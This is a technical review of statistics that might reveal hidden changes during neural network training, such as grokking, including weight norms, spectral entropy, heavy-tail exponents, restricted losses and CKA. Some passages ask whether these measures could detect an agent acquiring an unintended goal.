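Networks A and B have the same weight norm and behave identically on red crosses, but A pursues red things and B pursues crosses. Weight decay favours C, so it would move either network towards C. The norm would fall along the same curve in both cases, even though A would be learning to pursue crosses and B would be learning to pursue red things.

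A more elaborate formula doesn't help if it ignores which weight belongs to which input. A and B contain the same two numbers in a different order, so any statistic based only on the sizes of the weights is the same for both. The singular values of a weight matrix also don't change when two of its columns are swapped.

### Sparsity, weight entropy and sensitivity to deletion

Golechha proposed three replacements for the norm. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that fall below a threshold τ. For D training examples and n neurons, with a_ij the activation of neuron j on example i, it is

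S = (1/D) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_j 1(a_ij < τ),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Absolute weight entropy uses only the weights of a layer:

H = −Σ |w_ij| log |w_ij|

Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output changes when one sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero. If P and P′ are the network's probabilities before and after the deletion, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, summed over the examples:

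C = Σ_i Σ_y P(y | x_i) log [P(y | x_i) / P′(y | x_i)]

On MNIST, Golechha found that activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise. Weight entropy stayed constant while the network was overfitting, then dropped sharply as the network generalized. All three measures tracked grokking whether the weight norm was falling or rising, which is an advantage over using the norm itself.

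Weight entropy is harder to interpret than its name suggests, though, because the absolute weights don't add up to 1 and so are not probabilities. A single weight contributes most when its absolute value is 1/e, about 0.37. The contribution shrinks towards zero for smaller weights and turns negative for absolute values above 1. The total can therefore fall either because most weights are shrinking or because some are becoming very large, which may be why it fell in both of Golechha's setups.

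Chou and colleagues mention a related proposal by Merrill and colleagues to track the sparsity of the weights that contribute to the output. This sparsity increases as grokking begins, so it gives little advance warning.

### Spectral entropy

Spectral entropy describes how evenly a network's activity is spread over the available directions. Truong, Truong and colleagues took the activations of the layer just before the output on 512 training pairs and computed their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Its d eigenvalues λ_k give the amount of variation along d independent directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p_k, and the normalized entropy is

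H̃ = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d.

H̃ is 1 if the variation is spread equally over all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. If four directions hold 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variation, H̃ is about 0.12. H̃ is a statistic of activations rather than weights, but DeMoss and colleagues had earlier applied this kind of entropy to the singular values of weight matrices, and the effective rank of an embedding matrix is closely related.

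Over ten runs on addition modulo 97, the entropy H̃ began at about 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, after about 14,360 steps. In every run, H̃ dropped rapidly by more than 0.05 before that point, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 when they generalized, so some must have generalized before H̃ fell to 0.609. These results contradict Truong, Truong and colleagues' own description of 0.609 as a threshold that every run crosses before it generalizes.

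The forecasts are more useful, though they again require finished runs on the same task. A power law fitted to nine of the runs could predict when the tenth would generalize. On average, the error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before generalization, but a single forecast could easily be wrong by several thousand steps. The distance from 0.609 accounted for about 51% of the variation in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the weight norm.

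Some evidence suggests the link is causal. The researchers blended 10% of another example's activations into each example during training, which kept the entropy from collapsing as it normally does. Generalization came about 5,000 steps later than it did without blending. When they also forced the weight norm to follow its ordinary course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalized within the time allowed. They acknowledge that blending may interfere with training in other ways.

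False alarms are a more serious problem. In an MLP learning addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network's activity had narrowed to a few directions, though not the ones needed for the task. Alarms can also come too late. On the rearrangements of five objects, the rapid-drop rule signaled before generalization in only five of ten runs.

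### The heavy-tail exponent and a late collapse

Prakash and Martin's measure compares a trained weight matrix with a random one. For a layer with an N by M weight matrix W, one computes the eigenvalues of

X = (1/N) WᵀW,

which show how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², and N ≥ M, then in a large matrix nearly all the eigenvalues would lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². Training usually adds a tail of larger eigenvalues, whose density falls off roughly as a power:

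ρ(λ) ~ λ^(−α)

The exponent α is the measure. With α = 4, the density at an eigenvalue ten times as large is 10,000 times lower, and with α = 2 it is only 100 times lower, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. In its simplest form, the estimate from n tail eigenvalues is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min).

The fitted exponent depends heavily on λ_min, the point where the tail is taken to begin. Prakash and Martin's software sets λ_min to the value that gives the closest fit. According to the theory behind the measure, a layer with an exponent above 5 or 6 is still close to random, an exponent of 2 is ideal, and an exponent below 2 indicates overfitting.

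They tested this on a three-layer network with 1,000 MNIST training images, no weight decay and enlarged initial weights. They trained for 10 million steps, whereas most grokking experiments stop soon after test accuracy has risen. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Chance on ten digits is 10%, so the fall was not to chance, as their abstract describes it.

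| Steps | Phase | Mean exponent | Traps in first layer | Traps in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Memorization | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | Peak test accuracy | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | Late collapse | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1 |

The last two columns count what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. To find them, one shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern among them. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should stay within the range for random weights, and a trap is an eigenvalue far above that range. A few enormous weights can cause a trap, because shuffling doesn't change their size. In the collapsed network, one first-layer weight was about −14.8.

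The traps were also a clue to what had gone wrong. At peak test accuracy, the input pattern that the first layer amplified most was a smooth ring. After the collapse, it resembled a handwritten 8, which suggests that the network had begun to store individual training images or something close to them. Few other weight statistics lead to a finding this specific.

Golechha's measures and the weight norm did worse. The norm kept rising through both the improvement and the collapse. Activation sparsity dipped slightly at peak accuracy and then resumed rising, but the same dip appeared in a run with weight decay where accuracy declined only slightly. Local circuit complexity stayed low. Weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, as Prakash and Martin (2025) had reported in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, an earlier version of the work. Golechha had found the same sharp fall when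 a network generalizes, so someone relying on weight entropy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

The exponent is less reliable than Prakash and Martin claimed in the earlier version, where they said that it distinguished all three phases on its own and gave early warning of the collapse. In 2026 they treat it as a secondary signal and report that it dropped below 2 just after test accuracy had fallen. The traps appeared at the onset of the collapse, so they detect it well but don't give early warning of it.

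In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, the mean exponent was 4.10 during memorization, 2.02 at peak accuracy and 3.89 after test accuracy had fallen back to an average of 68%. This time the exponent rose during the collapse, nearly to its value during memorization, so it did not distinguish the two phases. There were no traps before the collapse and an average of 4.9 per layer after it, so the number of traps did distinguish them.

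In a Fourier analysis of this network, the same three frequencies dominated the embeddings in all three phases, but their share of the total fell from about 89% at peak accuracy to 12% after the collapse. Prakash and Martin call this catastrophic forgetting. But the averaged logits still favoured the correct answer, and the attention step had kept the right frequencies, so the addition algorithm may have been obscured more than forgotten.

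They also applied the exponent to OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Many layers had exponents below 2, which the researchers suggest may hurt performance in unpredictable ways. But they don't show this happening, and they acknowledge that the link between exponent and performance depends on context. A low exponent in a working language model may be harmless.

### How many changes each statistic shows

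These studies mostly describe curves instead of running a formal detector on them, so the counts below include only changes that are clear from the descriptions.

| Statistic | Changes up to peak test accuracy | During the late collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, modular addition in an MLP | Two: a rise, then a fall | Not tested |
| Weight norm, parity matching | One, at about the same time as the test loss | Not tested |
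| Weight norm, MNIST without weight decay | None: a steady rise | Keeps rising |
| Activation sparsity | One, just before generalization | Keeps rising after a slight dip |
| Absolute weight entropy | One, with generalization | Drops again |
| Local circuit complexity | One, around generalization | Stays low |
| Spectral entropy | One long fall, usually steepest shortly before generalization | Not tested |
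| Heavy-tail exponent | One, with generalization | Falls below 2 on MNIST, rises on addition |
| Correlation traps | None | One: a jump from zero |

Counts this low would leave researchers with few stretches of training to examine. The counts are low partly because of the choice of tasks, since each of these small networks had one thing to learn and most learned it in a single step. In a model that acquires many abilities at overlapping times, a rise in the total weight norm due to one ability can cancel a fall due to another.

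## Restricted losses when the circuit is not known

The restricted loss for modular addition kept five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues had found in the finished network. If nobody has reverse-engineered the network, researchers can decide what to keep and what to delete from the rule behind the correct answers, if they know it. Otherwise they can wait for the last checkpoint and take the component from there, or delete nothing and look for structure in how the loss changes.

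### Keeping the part that follows the rule

In the parity-matching task, Lin and Wang knew the rule but not the circuit, so they kept the checkerboard of correct answers. If L is the 48 by 48 table of the network's logits for all input pairs, with rows i and columns j numbered from 0, the checkerboard is

R_ij = (−1)^(i+j) / 48

The amount of checkerboard in the network's output is

a = Σ L_ij R_ij.

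Lin and Wang computed the restricted loss on test pairs, using the table's mean plus aR as the logits. They computed the excluded loss on training pairs, using L − aR as the logits.

The logit favours the correct answer by an average of a/48 over all pairs. If the mean logit is close to zero, the restricted loss is ln(1 + e^(−a/48)), which is 0.69 when a/48 is 0, 0.31 when it is 1, and 0.05 when it is 3.

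Lin and Wang tracked the restricted and excluded losses in four runs with clear plateaus that lasted thousands of epochs. The restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. They measured every 25 epochs during the plateau, so the lead time was about two measurements. The excluded loss kept falling until near the transition, when it rose.

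In modular addition, the algorithm had grown in the outputs for thousands of epochs while leftover memorization masked it. In parity matching, memorization seems to have had little to mask, since the checkerboard was almost absent from the last hidden layer too until about the time the network generalized. Having only two possible answers probably also shortened the lead time. Nearly nine in ten pairs were not in the training set, so a rise in the average lead is mostly an improvement on unseen pairs, which lowers the test loss almost at once.

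So a measure can give almost no warning even when researchers supply the right answer to every input. A long lead time requires the chosen component to grow while something else keeps it from affecting behaviour. Brief changes to the weight decay began to have orderly effects about 4,000 epochs before the parity-matching networks generalized, so the networks were already changing in some way, but the restricted loss didn't reflect this.

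Lead times also depend on which events one compares. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, computed the original restricted loss for 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97. On average, this loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. But 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, test accuracy was already about 16%, well above the chance level of about 1%. The 1,966-step lead is not directly comparable with Lin and Wang's 50 epochs, because they compared the starts of two falls, while Mehendale and Chopra compared the middle of one change with the near-completion of another.

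### Computing the component before training

For group operations, the rule also determines which internal directions a network should use. Chughtai and colleagues had to inspect the finished network to learn which representations it used. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, narrowed the candidates before training.

Their main task was again combining rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. Each coordinate of the network's embeddings is therefore a list of 120 numbers, and each representation corresponds to a block of directions in that 120-dimensional space. The following matrix keeps one block and deletes the rest:

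P = (d/120) Σ_g χ(g) T(g)

Here d is the size of the representation's matrices, χ(g) is the trace of its matrix for the rearrangement g, and T(g) reorders the 120 elements the way combining each of them with g does. All of these come from the task's multiplication table. A useful block has to distinguish all 120 elements. The smallest blocks that do so have 16 dimensions, and there are two of them.

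Jeong and colleagues measured alignment, the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in such a block. Alignment is about 0.133 (16/120) in a random network. In twenty ordinary runs, the networks had memorized their training pairs by step 390 but generalized at a median of step 64,050. Median alignment was 0.545 when they generalized and 0.905 at the end of training, and the embeddings concentrated in the same one of the two blocks in every run.

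They also split the logits into a part that follows the group's structure and a memorizing remainder. At step 10,000, 96% of the structured part was in a block that records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. A network using only that block can answer at most one pair in 60 correctly. So a restricted loss that kept everything with group structure would have kept mostly a block that cannot solve the task by itself. The useful block started growing in the middle of the delay, but it overtook the even-or-odd block only in the last stretch before generalization.

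The evidence for a causal link is good. When Jeong and colleagues rotated the embeddings towards the useful block at step 5,000, the median delay shrank by a factor of 2.2. When they confined the embeddings to the block from the start, the median network generalized at step 150.

However, generalization does not occur at any particular level of alignment. Eight of the twenty runs generalized fully even though their alignment peaked between 0.33 and 0.58. The method also requires the network to receive the group elements directly. If the inputs first pass through an ordinary encoder, the computed block is no better than a random one of the same size. For a task without algebraic structure, there is no block to compute.

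### Taking the component from the final checkpoint

A researcher who doesn't know the rule can wait until training ends, find the part of the network that produces its predictions, and look for that part in earlier checkpoints. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, did this on sparse parity with 40 input bits, three of them relevant. Their network had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. They ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights, then found the fewest top-ranked neurons they could keep without changing any prediction on a chosen set of inputs.

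Six neurons were enough in three runs, and eight were enough in the other two. Merrill and colleagues then traced this final subnetwork back through training and compared it with the rest of the network and with a random group of neurons of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until slightly before the transition, when the subnetwork's norm began to grow rapidly. At the transition, the subnetwork's predictions came to match the full network's on test inputs, while the remaining neurons' predictions got worse.

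None of this required interpreting the network, and it made interpretation easier by reducing 1,000 neurons to a handful. Merrill and colleagues noticed that a circuit of either eight or six neurons can compute the product of three bits, and they speculate that their networks learned variants of these circuits.

Agreement with the full network is a poor measure of hidden progress, though. During memorization, the full network is near chance on unseen inputs, so a subnetwork that had already learned the rule would agree with it only about half the time. Detecting hidden progress would require measuring the subnetwork's loss against the correct answers.

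Even that loss could be misleading, because the final component may not be the one that first produced the behaviour. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network trained on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The network performed well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, using a circuit much larger than its final one. The final circuit did not generalize on its own until about epoch 3,000, so a restricted loss based on it would have shown the change about 2,000 epochs late.

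The same problem arises with singular directions. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each acting along one direction with a strength given by its singular value. Keeping only the k strongest pieces gives the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix. In their finished transformers, Mehendale and Chopra could reduce the embedding matrix to about 8 of its 97 directions, or the matrix leading into the MLP to 13 of 128, and keep at least 99% of the test accuracy. With random subspaces of the same size, accuracy was at most 12.5%.

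Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, which had no attention step, needed about 89 of 128 directions at the end of training. They compared these with the 89 strongest directions at about the time the MLPs generalized. The overlap was 0.837, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random subspaces of that size score 0.773. The overlap kept rising for tens of thousands of steps. The MLPs therefore assembled most of their final subspace after they generalized, and a measure based on that subspace would have missed much of what they were using when they generalized.

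### Doing without the final checkpoint

To avoid waiting, one can count how many of its own strongest directions each checkpoint needs when the rest are deleted. The count depends on what the deletion has to preserve. In the MLPs, keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122 directions both before the transition and at step 20,000. The number needed to preserve test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, but this doesn't necessarily mean the MLPs became simpler. The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer had grown more than fourfold, so deletions could distort the outputs more before any prediction changed.

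In the transformers, the count based on outputs fell from between 27 and 53 directions per matrix to between 11 and 17. For three of the four matrices, however, half of that fall was complete only when test accuracy had reached about 60%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) likewise reports that, on two language-like tasks, the gap in strength between the top two singular directions widened mostly after the network had generalized.

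Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, worked with individual weights. At each checkpoint, they marked the largest weights as the ones to keep. They then compared the selections made 2,000 epochs apart, using the Jaccard distance:

1 − (weights in both selections) / (weights in either selection)

If two selections of 40 weights share 30, the distance between them is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. In a network learning addition modulo 67, the distance peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was changing fastest. The researchers also reset the selected weights to their starting values and retrained only those. Networks retrained this way from selections made before epoch 25,000 did not fully generalize, and their performance corresponded to the original network's test accuracy at the time of selection. The selections therefore contained little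 progress that test accuracy did not already show.

Searching for a good subnetwork might reveal more than picking the largest weights. Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a memorizing network and trained only the choice of which ones to delete. Test accuracy rose to 92% on average. However, earlier work had used the same search method to find good subnetworks in random, untrained weights, so a powerful enough search can create the structure it is supposed to detect. The rise in accuracy therefore does not show that the memorizing network already contained most of a general solution.

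Researchers can also use the architecture to choose the component in advance. Chou and colleagues, for example, keep everything below the last layer and fit a new last layer, which requires the task's class labels but not knowledge of the circuit.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, think that averaging the loss over all examples and all weights hides many sudden changes. Their method, POLCA, therefore splits the loss by both example and weight, without deleting anything.

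1. At regular checkpoints, compute the direction in weight space along which the training loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.
2. For each example x, direction b and interval between checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along b. The main term is ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩, the slope of that example's loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b. With a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.2. The method adds a correction for curvature.
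3. Add up these changes over time, which gives one curve per example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column. The researchers gave the method no information about carrying, but they knew which digits required it and could check whether any group consisted mainly of those digits.

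| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's whole loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss split along the sharpest directions | 97% | 36% |

Random directions did nearly as well at isolating carries, so the split by direction may matter more for that than which directions one uses. The choice mattered much more for hidden breakthroughs, which Kangaslahti and colleagues define as those that come after step 1,000, when the overall loss is already flat. They date a breakthrough to the step t at which the following quantity is largest, with Δ = 100 steps:

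[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This detector assigns a breakthrough even to a curve that falls smoothly, because every curve has a point where this quantity is largest. For a falling loss, the formula as written also picks out the point where a drop levels off rather than where it begins. The low figure for random directions is some evidence that the detector doesn't find late breakthroughs everywhere. But 36% is a share of groups rather than a count of separate events, and the same skill can appear in several groups. Three groups, for example, each consisted of at least 90% carries.

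The second test used a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers discarded four of the 30 directions because the average loss along them had risen. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one group they could describe with at most two parts of speech. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, when the loss fell for phrases that rename a preceding noun, it rose for similar-looking phrases such as list items, and vice versa, so the changes partly cancelled in the average.

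This method comes close to finding changes first and naming them afterwards, but it currently works only in retrospect because it uses the whole run to choose directions and group the curves. It also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models. The method doesn't show that a direction is necessary for a skill. Testing that would require blocking movement along the direction during training and seeing whether the model still learned to carry.

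### What the restriction would be for a goal

For a suspected goal, a restriction like Lin and Wang's would keep the part of the agent's action scores that matches the pattern of moves the goal recommends. We would then measure how much reward that part earns on its own. For the agent among the coloured spheres, "follow the other bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" recommend the same pattern of moves in training, so the restrictions for the two goals would keep the same part of the scores and produce the same curve.

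Adding a few unusual situations helps only a little. Suppose the two goals recommend the same option in 95 of 100 two-way choices. If we code the options as +1 and −1, the two patterns of recommendations have an overlap of (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9. An agent that only follows the bot would then have an overlap of 0.9 with the wrong candidate goal. Only the other five choices separate the goals, and someone needs to have both candidates in mind to know that those five matter.

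Researchers can prune the finished agent without naming a goal at the start, but by then the agent has acquired whatever goal it has. The neurons left after pruning would also include those for steering and avoiding obstacles. To separate these from the neurons that determine where the agent goes, researchers would need situations in which the same skills serve different goals, which they would have to choose with particular goals in mind.

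The approach of Kangaslahti and colleagues looks more promising, because following the bot and working out the order might depend on different directions in weight space even if they earn the same reward. A late breakthrough along one direction could reflect a new goal or only a new skill. To find out which, researchers would have to undo the movement along that direction and watch the agent when the bot takes the wrong route.

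## Representation similarity and geometry across checkpoints

Researchers can also look for hidden change by running the same inputs through two checkpoints, recording the activations in one layer, and measuring how much they differ. They don't need labels, knowledge of the mechanism, or a component to keep or delete, but they do have to choose the inputs.

### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing activations neuron by neuron would flag changes that don't affect the network's output, such as two neurons swapping roles during training while the next layer's weights swap to match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) avoids this problem by comparing the relations between inputs. Two checkpoints count as similar if the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both.

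Their index is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations at the two checkpoints, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an agent sees four objects:

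| Object | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Red ball | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue cross | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Blue ball | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

At checkpoint A, the activations for a red cross are closer to those for a red ball than to those for a blue cross, and at checkpoint B the reverse is true. The CKA of A and B is 128/272, or about 0.47. Checkpoint C is A with its two neurons swapped, so the CKA of A and C is 1. Doubling every activation at one checkpoint would also leave CKA unchanged.

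A drop in CKA between neighbouring checkpoints shows that the relations among the chosen inputs have changed, but behaviour may have stayed the same. Suppose the agent approaches any object with a positive score, and the score is half the first neuron's activation at checkpoint A and the full activation at checkpoint B. If red objects score +1 and blue objects −1 at both checkpoints, the agent approaches only the red ones at both, even though CKA is only 0.47.

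The agent's goal can also change while CKA stays at 1. If the activations stayed the same as at A but the score began to depend on the second neuron instead of the first, the agent would pursue crosses instead of red things. The choice of inputs can hide a change as well. If the inputs included only red crosses and blue balls, the CKA of A and B would be 1, because colour and shape would always change together.

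Similar mismatches occur in real networks. In networks trained on a series of tasks, *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports a CKA of only about 0.64 between neighbouring checkpoints in the earliest layers, with large differences between networks. A detector that flagged every value below 0.8 would have flagged these layers constantly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in models trained on geometric tasks about cities. Plots of their activations at six checkpoints looked essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising.

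A single input can also dominate CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which moving the activations for one input reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random activations when a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs. This happens because random activations make all inputs about equally dissimilar, so any two such layers have much the same pattern of similarities between inputs. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

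*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA was insensitive to moderate differences and tracked errors on unfamiliar kinds of input poorly. This may be the most worrying result for anyone interested in goals, because a wrong goal is most likely to show up on unfamiliar inputs.

A drop in CKA is worth investigating when it is larger than the usual variation between neighbouring checkpoints, but a steady CKA is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

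### Representations that improve gradually

CKA doesn't indicate whether a change is an improvement. To find out, Chou and colleagues split each network into two parts. The encoder φ is everything below the last layer, and the readout W is the last layer, which turns the encoder's N activations into logits:

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder can become more useful for unseen inputs while the readout is still fitting peculiarities of the training data. Accuracy depends on both parts, so it can stay low while one of them improves.

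Critical dimension, which Chou and colleagues compute from random projections of activations grouped by correct answer, measures the encoder alone. If p(m) is the probability that flat boundaries can still separate the groups in m dimensions, then

N_crit = Σ (1 − p(m)),

summed over m from 1 to N. A lower value means that the groups are easier to separate.

Random projections reveal differences between representations that do not affect the accuracy of the best possible boundary. Suppose two bell-shaped clouds of points have centres 4 units apart, and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however far the clouds spread sideways. If we project the points onto a line at 45 degrees to the line between the centres, accuracy is still 97.5% when the sideways standard deviation is 0.2, but it falls to 92% when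 that deviation is 1 and to 65% when it is 5. A readout that has not found the best direction is therefore much more accurate when the clouds are narrow.

Chou and colleagues tracked critical dimension in MLPs and transformers on three tasks: modular addition, rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity. They defined the onset of generalization as the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity. Some earlier work attributed grokking to a switch from nearly fixed internal features to changing ones. On a strict reading of that account, critical dimension should stay level until the onset and then drop.

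The measure fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, between 20 and 80% of the total fall on training inputs came before the onset, as did between 5 and 50% of the fall on test inputs. Chou and colleagues conclude that the visible jump in accuracy has no matching jump inside the network.

The evidence is weaker for some of these networks than for others. In networks where only 5% of the fall on test inputs came before the onset, nearly all the measured improvement on unseen cases came during or after the jump. The transformer on sparse parity clearly grokked in only one of three runs. Still, the encoders were evidently changing in a useful direction while accuracy was flat.

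The readout helps explain why generalization is delayed in grokking. Chou and colleagues used CKA to compare the similarities between inputs' activations with a table of which inputs share a correct answer. A high CKA value means a new readout trained on those activations would make fast initial progress. During the plateau in test accuracy, this value was typically much higher for training inputs than for test inputs, so updates to the readout favoured the training data. The difference shrank as the networks generalized and was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

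The third measure, the probe gap, is the difference in accuracy between the network's own readout and a new one fitted to the frozen encoder with strong weight decay. It cast doubt on a well-known example of grokking, which Liu and colleagues had produced on 1,000 MNIST images by enlarging the initial weights. When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new readout's accuracy was falling and critical dimension was rising before the network generalized, so the encoder was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay in generalization and these warning signs disappeared.

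They call this case spurious grokking. Golechha also trained on 1,000 MNIST images, as did Prakash and Martin, so some of their weight-statistic results may be specific to this unusual kind of training.

Measures of shape can also distinguish between ways of learning the same task. In the MLPs, the group centres came to point in more similar directions during training, while the directions of variation within groups became less similar. The opposite happened in the transformers. These measures are more informative than a single number, but they don't identify the algorithm that either network learned.

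These measures depend on the task's labels, but researchers don't need labelled test data to use them because their values on training and test inputs mostly moved together. However, a gradual fall in critical dimension provides little signal for a detector that looks for sudden changes in class separability.

### A rank that settles long after generalization

Effective rank needs no labels. It is a count of how many directions a matrix uses appreciably. If σ_k are the singular values of a matrix, one common version is

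R = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), with p_k = σ_k² / Σ_j σ_j².

With four equal singular values, R is 4. If the shares p_k are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, R is about 1.2. Researchers often apply this formula to the embedding matrix.

Many studies of grokking measure a network's structure at the moment it generalizes. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tested whether these measurements also describe the fully trained network. Truong, who also led the spectral entropy study, trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59, holding the weight norm at various multiples of its usual value. Training continued to step 200,000, long after most of the networks had generalized.

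In the MLPs that generalized fully, the embedding's effective rank was still three to five times its settled value when test accuracy reached 90%, the threshold used to define generalization. In the networks that learned addition fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The rank settled a median of 18,000 steps after generalization on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, roughly as long as the networks had taken to generalize. The delay depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as settled, but the median stayed above 10,000 steps under every rule Truong tried.

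Measuring the rank too early could also hide differences between networks. When Truong held the norm at its usual value, the rank was about 46 at generalization and settled near 42. With the norm 5% higher, the rank was about 48 at generalization but settled near 12.

The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In a one-layer transformer, the early reading was only 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, though the median delay was about 27,000 steps. In a smaller experiment, Truong found that 87% of the total fall in rank had occurred by the time a transformer without normalization layers generalized, compared with 66% for an MLP and 25% for a transformer with a standard type of normalization layer. These figures come from few runs, but the first two show that most of the compression can happen before generalization. The long delay is the time until compression finishes, so a detector that looked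 for the start of the fall might signal much earlier.

The rank may still change after a long plateau. In some MLPs with low weight decay, it levelled off at about 22 after generalization and later fell to about 4 as the weight norm doubled.

Other quantities change before generalization. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of synchronization among a network's Fourier components reached its later level an average of about 1,700 steps before generalization. Spectral entropy also dropped rapidly about 1,000 steps before generalization. Tang and colleagues looked for loops in the cloud of points formed by the embeddings, which we would expect if a network places numbers on a circle. These loops became prominent later, about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose.

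### Measures that use activations without labels

Local intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the activations vary in around a given point. A sheet of paper crumpled up in a room has a local dimension of about two, even though the room has three. *Less is More* (2025) estimates it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the probability that r₂ is at least t times r₁ is

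P(r₂/r₁ ≥ t) = t^(−d).

The chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as its nearest is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a flat surface and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions. The observed ratios of these distances can therefore be used to estimate the dimension, d. The researchers repeated this in small neighbourhoods and averaged the results.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 197, using 10 to 50% of the possible sums, and measured local dimension on the training data only. The dimension rose at first in every run, then dropped significantly in the runs that later generalized. With 10 or 15% of the data, it stayed mostly flat after the initial rise, and those networks did not generalize within 60,000 steps. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in all cases, so it could not have distinguished the two groups.

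The drop began at about the same time as validation accuracy started to rise, although the abstract describes this as predicting grokking. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't require validation data. The timing may also differ between settings. Truong mentions earlier work by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in which intrinsic dimension rose briefly at the onset of generalization on modular division before falling to a lower level.

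Local dimension also responded to overfitting in a language model that learned to classify emotions. It fell from about 9.9 to 7.25 during the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 while the validation loss got worse. Training a language model on one collection of dialogues clearly lowered the local dimension on similar dialogues but hardly at all on Wikipedia text or Reddit comments, so the measure can change little on inputs unrelated to what the model is learning. The absolute values depend on the sampling settings, so only changes within one model are easy to interpret.

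O-information measures whether groups of neurons mostly repeat one another or carry information only in combination. For n variables Z₁, …, Z_n with entropy H, it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)].

Three neurons that always show the same random bit have Ω = 1, which indicates redundancy. If two neurons show independent random bits and the third shows whether those bits differ, Ω = −1, which indicates synergy. In the second case, any two neurons are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

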